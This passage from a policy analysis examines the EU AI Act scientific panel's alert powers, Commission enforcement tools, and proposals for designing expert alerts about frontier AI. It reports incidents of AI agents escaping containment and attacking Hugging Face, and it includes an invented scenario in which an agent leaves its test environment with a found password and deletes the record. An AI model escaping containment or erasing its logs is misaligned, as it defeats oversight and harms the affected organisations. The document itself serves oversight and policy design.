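If the Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, where EU governments are represented. The panel's secretariat then appoints three members to advise the Commission on the measures. The main powers are in *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* of the Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, adds detailed rules on testing models and a power to act urgently.

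| Legal basis | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | It needs them to check compliance or for the panel's work |
| Article 92 | Test the model | The Office has consulted the AI Board, and either the company's information is not enough to check compliance or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| Article 93 | Request compliance or measures to reduce a risk, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The request is necessary and appropriate; for measures to reduce a systemic risk, a test must first have raised serious concern |
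| 2026 regulation | Order urgent interim measures, such as blocking a release | There is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act |

On paper, the Commission has strong powers to test models. It can demand the same access to a model as the company's own employees, including access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and can make the company stop logging what the testers do. It can appoint panel members as testers without an open call for candidates. The panel could therefore raise a suspicion in an alert, and some of its members could then investigate it directly. Members of the UN panel have no right to do this.

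The Commission can use its urgent power in response to an alert only if there is an apparent breach of the Act. If a company had followed every rule and its model still turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to use its slower powers.

Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the legal blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

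The Commission can use all these powers without an alert. Article 92 mentions alerts only as a particular reason for testing a model. An alert adds a deadline for the Office to make a decision that it would otherwise not have to make.

### Closing an alert without giving reasons

If the Office decides not to take any measures, it closes the alert. The 2025 regulation doesn't expressly require it to explain this decision to the panel, even though an alert is the most serious step the panel can take. The drafters did require the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information from a company, or a national regulator's request for the panel's help.

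The panel could still argue that it has a right to reasons, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions. However, this duty is part of each person's right to good administration, and it's unclear whether an advisory panel could rely on it. Recital 163, an explanatory note in the Act, also describes alerts as something "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers, and an explanatory note can't override it.

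The procedure is therefore weaker than the duty to act or explain that applies to the Systemic Risk Board's recommendations, but stronger than the rule for the Board's warnings, which require no decision.

A duty to give reasons may not make much difference, because duties to reply have had mixed results elsewhere. The main argument for one here is that it would expose bad reasons, such as the one Japan's nuclear regulator accepted from TEPCO in 2002. The AI Act allows the Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before demanding information, testing a model or requesting measures. If the company persuaded the Office that an alert was mistaken, the panel might never hear the argument, although its members would be well placed to find a flaw in it.

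### Independence from companies and from the AI Office

The panel is better protected from company influence than the UN panel. Unlike UN panel members, its members can't be employees of an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, while they serve. The EU must also publish every member's declaration of interests, and the European Commission has posted them on its website with the members' biographies. The Commission says most members work in academia.

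The ban does not cover past employment. Groups that test AI models often need a company's cooperation, and METR accepted free access to OpenAI's models while investigating the break-in. The panel's secretariat has to decide whether such ties are a conflict of interest. The panel's members include Hjalmar Wijk, one of METR's investigators, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel. Their knowledge is valuable, but because Bengio sits on both panels, agreement between them is not fully independent confirmation.

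The panel depends much more on the AI Office, the body it is supposed to warn. The Office runs its secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The secretariat proposes the panel's rules of procedure and must agree to them, so it can block a voting rule that the panel wants. The Commission chose all 60 members and decides whether to renew their two-year terms. It also appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës for these posts.

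This control has limits. Members must not take instructions from anyone and can start work on an alert whenever they like. The regulation allows the Commission to dismiss members for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality, but not for sending an unwelcome alert.

The pay rules could still discourage alerts. The Commission pays members for work the Office requests, but they can claim only expenses for an alert they start themselves. Most members have other jobs, so a long unpaid investigation would compete with paid work. If the Office acted on the alert, it could pay three members to advise on the response.

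### Getting information from companies

The panel has no power to demand information itself. It has to ask the AI Office, which can refuse, and the procedure has several steps:

- The Commission appoints a rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task.
- At least a third of the members (20 of 60) authorise the rapporteur to make a request.
- The rapporteur shows that the task is impossible without the information and that the request asks for no more than necessary.
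- The Office has two weeks to assess the request and can stop the clock as it can with an alert.
- If the Office agrees, the Commission may send the request to the company.

It isn't clear that members who start an alert on their own initiative can use this procedure. They need a rapporteur to make the request, and the regulation says only that the Commission "may" appoint one. This gap is odd because Recital 163 says the procedure exists partly to equip the panel to send alerts.

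Even a successful request gives the information to only three people, the rapporteur and two contributors. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 members would have to vote for it without seeing the company's documents. They would have to trust whatever their colleagues could tell them under the confidentiality rules. Cautious scientists may not want to accuse a company on evidence they can't check. Still, there are good reasons to protect trade secrets, and an AI company's internal security reports could help an attacker.

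These limits matter most for dangers that only the company knows about. For example, the panel could not have asked OpenAI about the escapes in May without some reason to suspect them. The panel can hold a hearing if three members request it and the chair agrees, but the regulation doesn't oblige companies to attend or answer questions.

### Would the public know about an alert?

No rule expressly requires anyone to publish an alert. The 2025 regulation lists what the secretariat must publish, and the list includes the panel's "opinions or recommendations" but not its alerts. The drafters probably did not mean "opinions" to include alerts, because the regulation treats alerts separately everywhere else and requires a secure channel for them. One could still argue that an alert is a kind of opinion, since sending alerts is one of the tasks the list refers to. Even if that argument succeeded,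 the secretariat could withhold trade secrets, other confidential business information, and anything touching on the EU's "strategic interests".

Keeping alerts secret has some advantages. A public alert about a security flaw could lead criminals to it, and a mistaken one could seriously harm a company. But the rules do not require the Office to publish an alert even after the danger has passed.

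The AI Office has no duty to report alerts that it closes, although it must inform the AI Board before it launches measures and must report regularly on the panel's requests for information, including those it refused. It could therefore close an alert without any government or member of the public learning that the panel had sent it. For the same reason, it is impossible to be certain that there has been no alert, although the European Commission's public accounts of the panel's work, the latest from 25 November, do not mention one.

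The panel has other ways to make a concern public. The secretariat must publish the conclusions of the panel's hearings and, with exceptions for confidential material, the panel's opinions. But neither would start the two-week period.

### A late start

The AI Act's article on the panel has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until a year later, so alerts could have provided useful early warnings in the meantime. But the panel had no members for most of that year. The Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and announced the appointments in June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*.

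The delay mattered less than one might expect, because the Office could not have used its powers in response to an alert before August 2026. But it meant the panel was only about five weeks old when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control of AI models. The agenda also covered how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, took part. The same day she said that the EU's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

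### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Within days, Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, says the Office had found that the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient.

*AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission's account of the panel's November meeting, says the panel contributed questions to these requests. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment and whether any had affected the EU. It also asked what they had since changed in their risk assessments, safety and security. Asking about every case was a good idea, because the Office may learn more from incidents that a company has not announced than from those already public.

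This is the panel's clearest influence so far, but it is modest. The break-ins were already public and the Office was dissatisfied with what the companies had volunteered, so it would probably have sent requests anyway. The panel may have improved the questions. An alert would have added little, because its purpose is to bring a danger to the Office's attention and the Office already knew about this one.

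It is also unclear whether the panel will see the answers. The 2025 regulation provides for access to information that the panel has formally requested through a rapporteur. Contributing questions to the Office's own request is a different procedure, and the Commission's account does not mention sharing the replies.

The panel first met in person on 23 November, nearly six months after its appointment, and was still planning most of its work. The Office briefed members on its enforcement work and invited them to suggest topics. The members then discussed the scope of their first projects, on testing methods, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

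### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Virkkunen's confidence in the existing rules depends on whether the Commission's powers extend to the agents' break-ins at other organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts have questioned this, because the break-ins happened during tests and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*).

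The exclusion does not seem to apply if a company tests a model that it already sells, because that testing does not happen "before" the model enters the market. If the model is unreleased, the wording favours the company. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That argument is easier to make if the company has another model on the market and its duties for that model include managing the risks of related research.

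The same question affects the panel, because an alert has to be about a general-purpose AI model. If an unreleased model does not count as one, the panel can't send an alert about it, however dangerous it is. The July break-in happened during an internal test, so this limit could rule out alerts when they are most needed.

The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn or recalled would be of little use in such a case anyway, because taking a model off the market does not stop the company from running it internally. The Commission would instead have to request measures that reduce the risk, and could face the same argument about whether the Act applies.

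The Commission may soon have to take a position. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

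## How to design an expert alert about frontier AI

The EU panel's alerts are hard to issue, and the AI Office can close them without giving reasons. Several governments are still working out their rules for frontier AI, so they could start with a better design.

Frontier AI differs from most of the earlier cases in ways that affect how an alert should be designed. Events can unfold within days, as the Hugging Face attack did. A few companies hold most of the evidence, and there are too few past accidents to estimate a probability easily. The leading developers are in the United States and China, so either government could suspect that a foreign safety alert is meant to slow its country's AI development.

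### Who can raise an alert, and on what evidence

Rather than rely only on its own members, a panel could accept evidence from company employees, independent testers and regulators, and let any three members open a case. This would help avoid the mistake made in Washington, where air traffic controllers knew that the helicopter route was dangerous but nobody had to answer them. Sifting the reports would take time, and some would come from rivals or from former employees with a grudge. The panel should pay members for this work, which the EU does not do when members start a case themselves.

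The panel also needs evidence that companies would rather not share. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents took over a German website in May 2026 and that company officials knew about it for weeks before the public did. In September, the campaign group ARI (2026) and its allies complained to US Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about such incidents with unreleased models.

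METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows what outside experts can learn from non-public evidence. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples missing from the public version of the report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a panel with only that evidence would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Even with this access, METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

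Regulators need to know how each company counts its test results, as well as the results themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request, OpenAI cautiously assumed that the model could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. Another company could count refusals as failures, which would make an equally dangerous model look safer. Martino Lena proposes a public list of the points at which companies make such judgements, so that a regulator can compare them.

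Companies object that access endangers their trade secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that NetChoice, a tech industry group, made this complaint about the audits and data-sharing in an early draft of a US bill. The concern is reasonable, but a panel can limit the risk by having members read documents in a secure room without taking copies. That would be safer than sending files to 60 people. It would also be fairer than asking most members to vote on evidence they have never seen.

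### How many votes an alert should need

A high threshold prevents false alarms but also blocks alerts about real dangers. Suppose a panel has 60 members who vote independently. If a danger is real, each member has a 45% chance of backing an alert. If it is not, the chance is 25%. The probability of exactly *k* votes is

C(60, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(60 − *k*),

where *p* is 0.45 or 0.25 and C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of 60. Adding up these probabilities from the threshold to 60 gives the chance of an alert, shown in the first two columns of percentages below.

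| Votes needed | Real danger, independent votes | No danger, independent votes | Real danger, shared evidence | No danger, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97% | 9% | 51% | 11% |
| 25 | 74% | 0.3% | 50% | 10% |
| 31 | 18% | under 0.01% | 50% | 10% |

Suppose the panel votes on 100 concerns, ten of which are real dangers. If an alert requires 31 votes, the panel will issue about two alerts, both correct, and miss eight dangers. If an alert requires only 20 votes, the panel will catch nearly all ten but also raise about eight false alarms. Catching eight more real dangers is worth eight false alarms if the alert only asks for further tests.

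The 31-vote rule is much less likely to produce an alert about a real danger when members don't vote. If 20 of the 60 are absent, the chance falls from 18% to about 1 in 35,000. The panel could avoid this by requiring a majority of the votes cast, with a minimum turnout.

But these experts would not vote independently. They read the same papers, listen to the same colleagues and, on the EU panel, rely on the three members who have seen the company's documents. The last two columns of the table allow for this. They assume that the shared evidence looks alarming half the time when a danger is real and one time in ten when it isn't. Each member has a 70% chance of backing an alert if the evidence looks alarming and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A member's average chance of backing an alert is still 45% when the danger is real and 25% when it isn't, but the threshold now makes almost no difference,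 because the members tend to be right or wrong together.

A panel whose members depend on the same evidence would therefore gain more from better evidence than from a different voting rule. The panel could give two small groups the same material and have them write separate assessments before anyone discusses the case. This would take more of the members' time, and it would not help if the company's data were misleading.

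A low threshold also has a political drawback, because a regulator could dismiss an alert that only a third of the panel supports. The US Food and Drug Administration departed from its advisers more often when they were divided. The panel should still publish the vote and the minority's reasons, because hiding a split would make the alert more persuasive than the evidence justifies.

### Two levels of alert

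Justifying extra tests takes much weaker evidence than justifying a delayed release. The original July version of the US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an incident would cause $1 billion in damage, and extra tests costing $2 million would avert half of it, the tests are worth doing once the chance of the incident is above 0.4%. If averting the same half takes a delay that costs $200 million, the chance has to be above 40%.

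A panel could therefore issue two levels of alert. It would need 20 votes to issue an inquiry alert, asking a regulator to obtain information or test a model. It would need a majority of the votes cast to issue an action alert, asking the regulator to restrict the model. More levels would add little unless each called for a different response, as the World Health Organization found with its six flu phases.

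Regulators might treat the lower level as permission to wait for the higher one, so they should have to reply to an alert at each level. The alert should also give the panel's estimate of the probability and the range of its members' estimates. Members will find this uncomfortable because they have little accident history to go on, but a regulator has to assume some probability even if the panel doesn't give one.

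### Naming the addressee and the measure

An alert can describe a danger, or it can also ask a particular regulator to take a specific action. The evidence from the earlier cases is mixed, but it gives some support to making such requests. At the least, an alert should go to a regulator with the power to act and include a rough estimate of what acting would cost.

Outside experts may not know a company's systems well enough to choose the best measure, so they could describe the result they want and let the company propose how to achieve it. For example, they could say that agents must not be able to delete their own logs. British air accident investigators now write their recommendations in much this way.

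The panel also needs a way to warn about dangers that several companies share, such as a risky training method. The EU panel has no way to do this. An alert about a method would probably have less effect than one about a single company, because no single company would be responsible for it. The panel should therefore ask the regulator to question every company that uses the method.

Some scientists will object that choosing measures is a job for politicians. The UN panel's mandate reflects this view and rules out recommendations. A panel could partly address the objection by offering two or three measures with estimated costs and leaving the choice to the regulator.

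### The deadline and the reply

The 90 days that US law allows for answering the NTSB would be far too long if agents were already escaping. The EU's two weeks are about right for most alerts. The chair of the House of Commons science committee also asked for a reply within two weeks, which she said she intended to publish, when she wrote to the UK's AI minister on 4 September 2026 about the Hugging Face attack. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), asked whether the UK's rules on reporting such incidents were adequate. Parliamentary committees usually allow longer. For example, the government has two months to answer the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

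An AI regulator could confirm receipt of an alert within a day, decide within three days whether it needs to act urgently, and send a full reply within 14 days. If it asks the panel a question, the clock should pause until the answer arrives, rather than start again from zero as it seems to under the EU rules.

A short deadline may produce an empty answer, like many of the replies to coroners in England. The rules should therefore require the regulator to respond to each of the panel's reasons and say which evidence it relied on. Japan's regulator heard only one side in 2002, so the panel should also see the company's arguments before the regulator decides.

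This would be a lot of work for an office as small as the EU's. The evidence for a duty to reply is also weak, but the duty costs little and lets people see when the reasons given in a reply are bad.

### What to publish

Publishing an alert immediately could help criminals or foreign spies, or harm a company unfairly, but keeping it secret permanently would let a regulator ignore it without the public knowing. The panel could keep the alert confidential until the regulator's reply is due, then publish both. Somebody independent of the company should decide what to remove before publication, unlike in the investigation at OpenAI.

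There are so few frontier developers that readers can often guess which one an alert concerns, even if it is heavily edited. In rare cases a flaw may be impossible to fix quickly, and the panel would have to wait longer to publish the alert. The register should still show that an alert exists and when the panel will next consider publishing it.

### Follow-up, withdrawal and review

A public register would show every alert, the regulator's reply and what happened next. It should distinguish between a regulator that did what the panel asked, one that solved the problem another way, and one that gave good reasons for doing nothing. The European Systemic Risk Board's grades do not clearly separate these cases. A small permanent staff who work for neither the panel nor the regulator should write the entries.

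The panel also has to be able to withdraw an alert. Investigators such as the NTSB seldom admit a mistake, so the panel could make withdrawal more routine by voting every six months on each open alert. Because a company might then try to delay until the next vote, an alert should stay in force unless the panel votes to withdraw it.

Judging the panel's record is much harder, because even good warnings about unlikely disasters will mostly look like false alarms. To make its record more useful, the panel could also make predictions that people can check soon, such as an 80% chance that further tests will find the same behaviour in another model. After 50 such predictions, reviewers could start to see whether the panel exaggerates. Members may choose easy predictions to improve their scores, so the reviewers should write some of the questions. They should also look at the concerns that the panel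 voted down, because a record of issued alerts leaves out the dangers that the panel missed.

### An invented alert, day by day

Larkfield is an invented company that plans to release a new AI agent in six weeks. An independent tester finds that the agent sometimes leaves its test environment by using a password it has found. The panel and the regulator then follow the rules described above.

| Day | What happens |
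|---|---|
| 1 | The tester reports that the agent escaped in 3 of 200 runs and then deleted the record. |
| 2 | Three panel members open a case, and the regulator demands Larkfield's own records at their request. |
| 5 | Larkfield supplies 2,000 runs without its usual safeguards, in which the agent escaped 26 times, and 500 runs with them, in which it never escaped. |
| 6 | At a hearing, Larkfield argues that its safeguards have solved the problem. |
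| 7 | The panel votes on an inquiry alert. It gets 27 votes for and 21 against, with 12 members not voting, and the panel sends it. |
| 8 | The regulator confirms receipt and orders Larkfield to keep all its logs. |
| 10 | The regulator decides that nothing more is urgent, because the agent is not yet on sale. |
| 12 | The regulator asks the panel a question, which stops the clock. |
| 14 | The panel answers, and the clock continues. |
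| 18 | The regulator sends the panel Larkfield's written arguments, and the panel has two days to respond. |
| 23 | The regulator publishes its reply with the alert and the vote. |

Larkfield's 500 runs without an escape are only limited evidence that the safeguards work. If the agent escaped in 0.6% of runs with the safeguards on, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no escapes in 500 runs. With a 0.6% escape rate, customers who gave the agent 100,000 tasks a day could see 600 escapes a day. The panel therefore asks for 5,000 more runs with the safeguards on, which would cost $2 million. It also asks Larkfield to stop using the agent internally until those runs are finished, which would cost $30 million.

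The panel's central estimate is a 1% chance that the fault will cause $1 billion in damage, which is an expected loss of $10 million. Its members' estimates range from 0.2% to 5%. The regulator orders the tests because they and the resulting fixes would save an expected $5 million if they averted half the loss. It refuses to stop internal use because a pause would cost about $30 million, three times the expected loss. Instead, it requires a person to approve each use of a password.

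A panel member who puts the chance at 5% can still object that the pause would save up to $50 million. Because the regulator has given its reasons, everyone can see that the disagreement is about the probability. The new tests may help settle that disagreement before the release date.

Under the EU's present rule, the same vote would have failed by four votes, and at most three members would have seen Larkfield's records. But even this faster procedure takes more than three weeks. If Larkfield's agent had already been attacking other companies, the regulator would have needed to use emergency powers on the first or second day, and the panel's vote would have come too late.

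### Canada's technology stability board

In September 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to other G7 governments about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The prime minister, Mark Carney, said a body like the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018, would make sense.

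The G20 countries set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, including the United States and China. They decide by consensus, and the FSB has no legal power over them. It identifies risks to the financial system, coordinates standards and has its members review one another's progress. It also publishes a yearly list of the world's most systemically important banks, but it does not inspect those banks or approve what they sell.

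The proposed board would therefore take its name and perhaps its membership from the FSB, but its job would be very different. Evaluating models before release requires technical staff, secure computers and access to each company's most valuable secrets. The FSB can leave inspection to its members because they already supervise their own banks. Few countries have a regulator that could inspect AI companies in the same way, and the US government has rejected international control of AI.

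A board more like the FSB would be easier to create. It could agree on what counts as a serious incident, exchange reports, and check whether each member had acted on the last alert. It would also provide a place to discuss the UN panel's warnings, which nobody currently has to answer. Reviews by fellow members would still be weak if rival governments protected their own companies. Requiring consensus would make this worse, because China or the United States could block criticism of its own developers.

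Canada's AI minister, Solomon, said on 3 December that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Several campaign groups and researchers have written an open letter asking EU leaders to support the idea (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also ask the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, which it could do without waiting for an international agreement.

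### What the UK committee wants

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's rules for AI. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it is not a regulator and relies on companies to cooperate. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. For example, Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

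A legal right to test models would help prevent blind spots like the one the UK's financial committee had about pension funds in 2018. Mandatory incident reports would also help, especially for a technology with little accident history, provided somebody analyses them.

The committee also says the UK lacks the power to restrict or halt a model and has weak controls on how companies use models internally before release. Controls on internal use would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. But as the committee acknowledges, companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. The UK could stop a company from selling a model to British customers, but not from running it in California. This limit is a good argument for the international convention on AI safety that the committee is also exploring ahead of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027.

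The report makes recommendations that the government can decline. If the government has the usual two months to respond, its reply is due around 18 January 2027. Past governments accepted only about 40% of recommendations from committees of this kind, and this committee is asking for new laws, which are harder to get than policy changes.

### The bills in the US Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which is law, that would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

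| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, before internal or external use |

The SAFE AI Act would provide the best evidence for an alert, because its evaluators would see models before a company used them internally. It also has the most serious timing problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, the delayed measures would begin in December 2028. Alerts could fill part of that gap, because a small panel takes less time to set up than a full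 testing regime.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers, because the United States has only about five frontier developers. It also warns that a check before release is effective only if the agency has enough people and tools to keep up. For now, the White House has chosen private testing. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Those auditors will have an obvious reason to avoid upsetting the companies that hire them.

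Another bill would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how far AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. A panel could use that data to warn about a trend before any model caused an accident.

All three main bills would give one department both the evaluations and the power to block models. The department could then act without the delay of persuading another agency, but it would have to judge its own mistakes if it approved a model that caused a disaster. Congress made the NTSB independent to avoid that conflict of interest. An outside panel to which the department had to respond would be an inexpensive way to reduce it here.

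### An accident investigator for AI

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a "National Algorithms Safety Board" in 2016, modeled partly on the NTSB. METR's call for independent investigations after the Hugging Face attack is more specific about the access investigators would need.

An investigator would suit AI even though the field has had so few disasters, because it could study escapes and break-ins that did little harm. Aviation safety staff should have studied the close passes over the Potomac in the same way. NTSB reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, and a similar rule for AI could make employees more willing to talk. Victims could not use the investigator's reports as evidence, but they could still use the underlying facts in court.

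The closest American precedent for an AI investigator is discouraging. In 2022 the government created the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major hacks. The board had no power to demand evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at US phone companies. An AI investigator would need a basis in law, its own budget and the right to enter a company without an invitation. Even then it would mostly learn from events that had already happened, so it could supply evidence to an expert panel but not replace the panel.

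### Should experts be able to give orders?

A panel with the power to halt a model would not have to persuade anyone else to act. This would save time when agents were already causing damage, and no minister could delay the response for political reasons.

But halting a model could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars and deprive its customers of a service they rely on. Voters can't remove the experts who make that decision, and many of the best-qualified people have ties to AI companies or to the groups that criticise them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concludes that decisions about acceptable risks "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament." Courts would also want reasons, and might overturn an order that ignored the cost to the company, as a US court did in the MetLife case.

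Giving a panel the power to issue orders could also make it more cautious. If every alert stopped a product, members would want much stronger evidence before voting to issue an alert, and early, tentative warnings would disappear. Some members might also resign to avoid being sued.

There is a stronger case for giving a panel direct powers to gather evidence than for letting it order a halt. It could have the right to demand documents, have a model tested and order a company to preserve its logs, subject to appeal to a court. A mistaken demand for documents does far less harm than a mistaken halt, and a power to give orders is of little use if the panel lacks the evidence to identify a danger.

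For emergencies, the law could let the panel's chair and two other members suspend a model for 72 hours while the regulator decides whether to extend the suspension. If the regulator did nothing, it would end. The panel would have to publish its reasons afterwards, and a court could award compensation if the members had acted without a reasonable basis. Companies would still object that three days offline can lose them customers for good. A 72-hour suspension would also do little about a model whose weights were already public.
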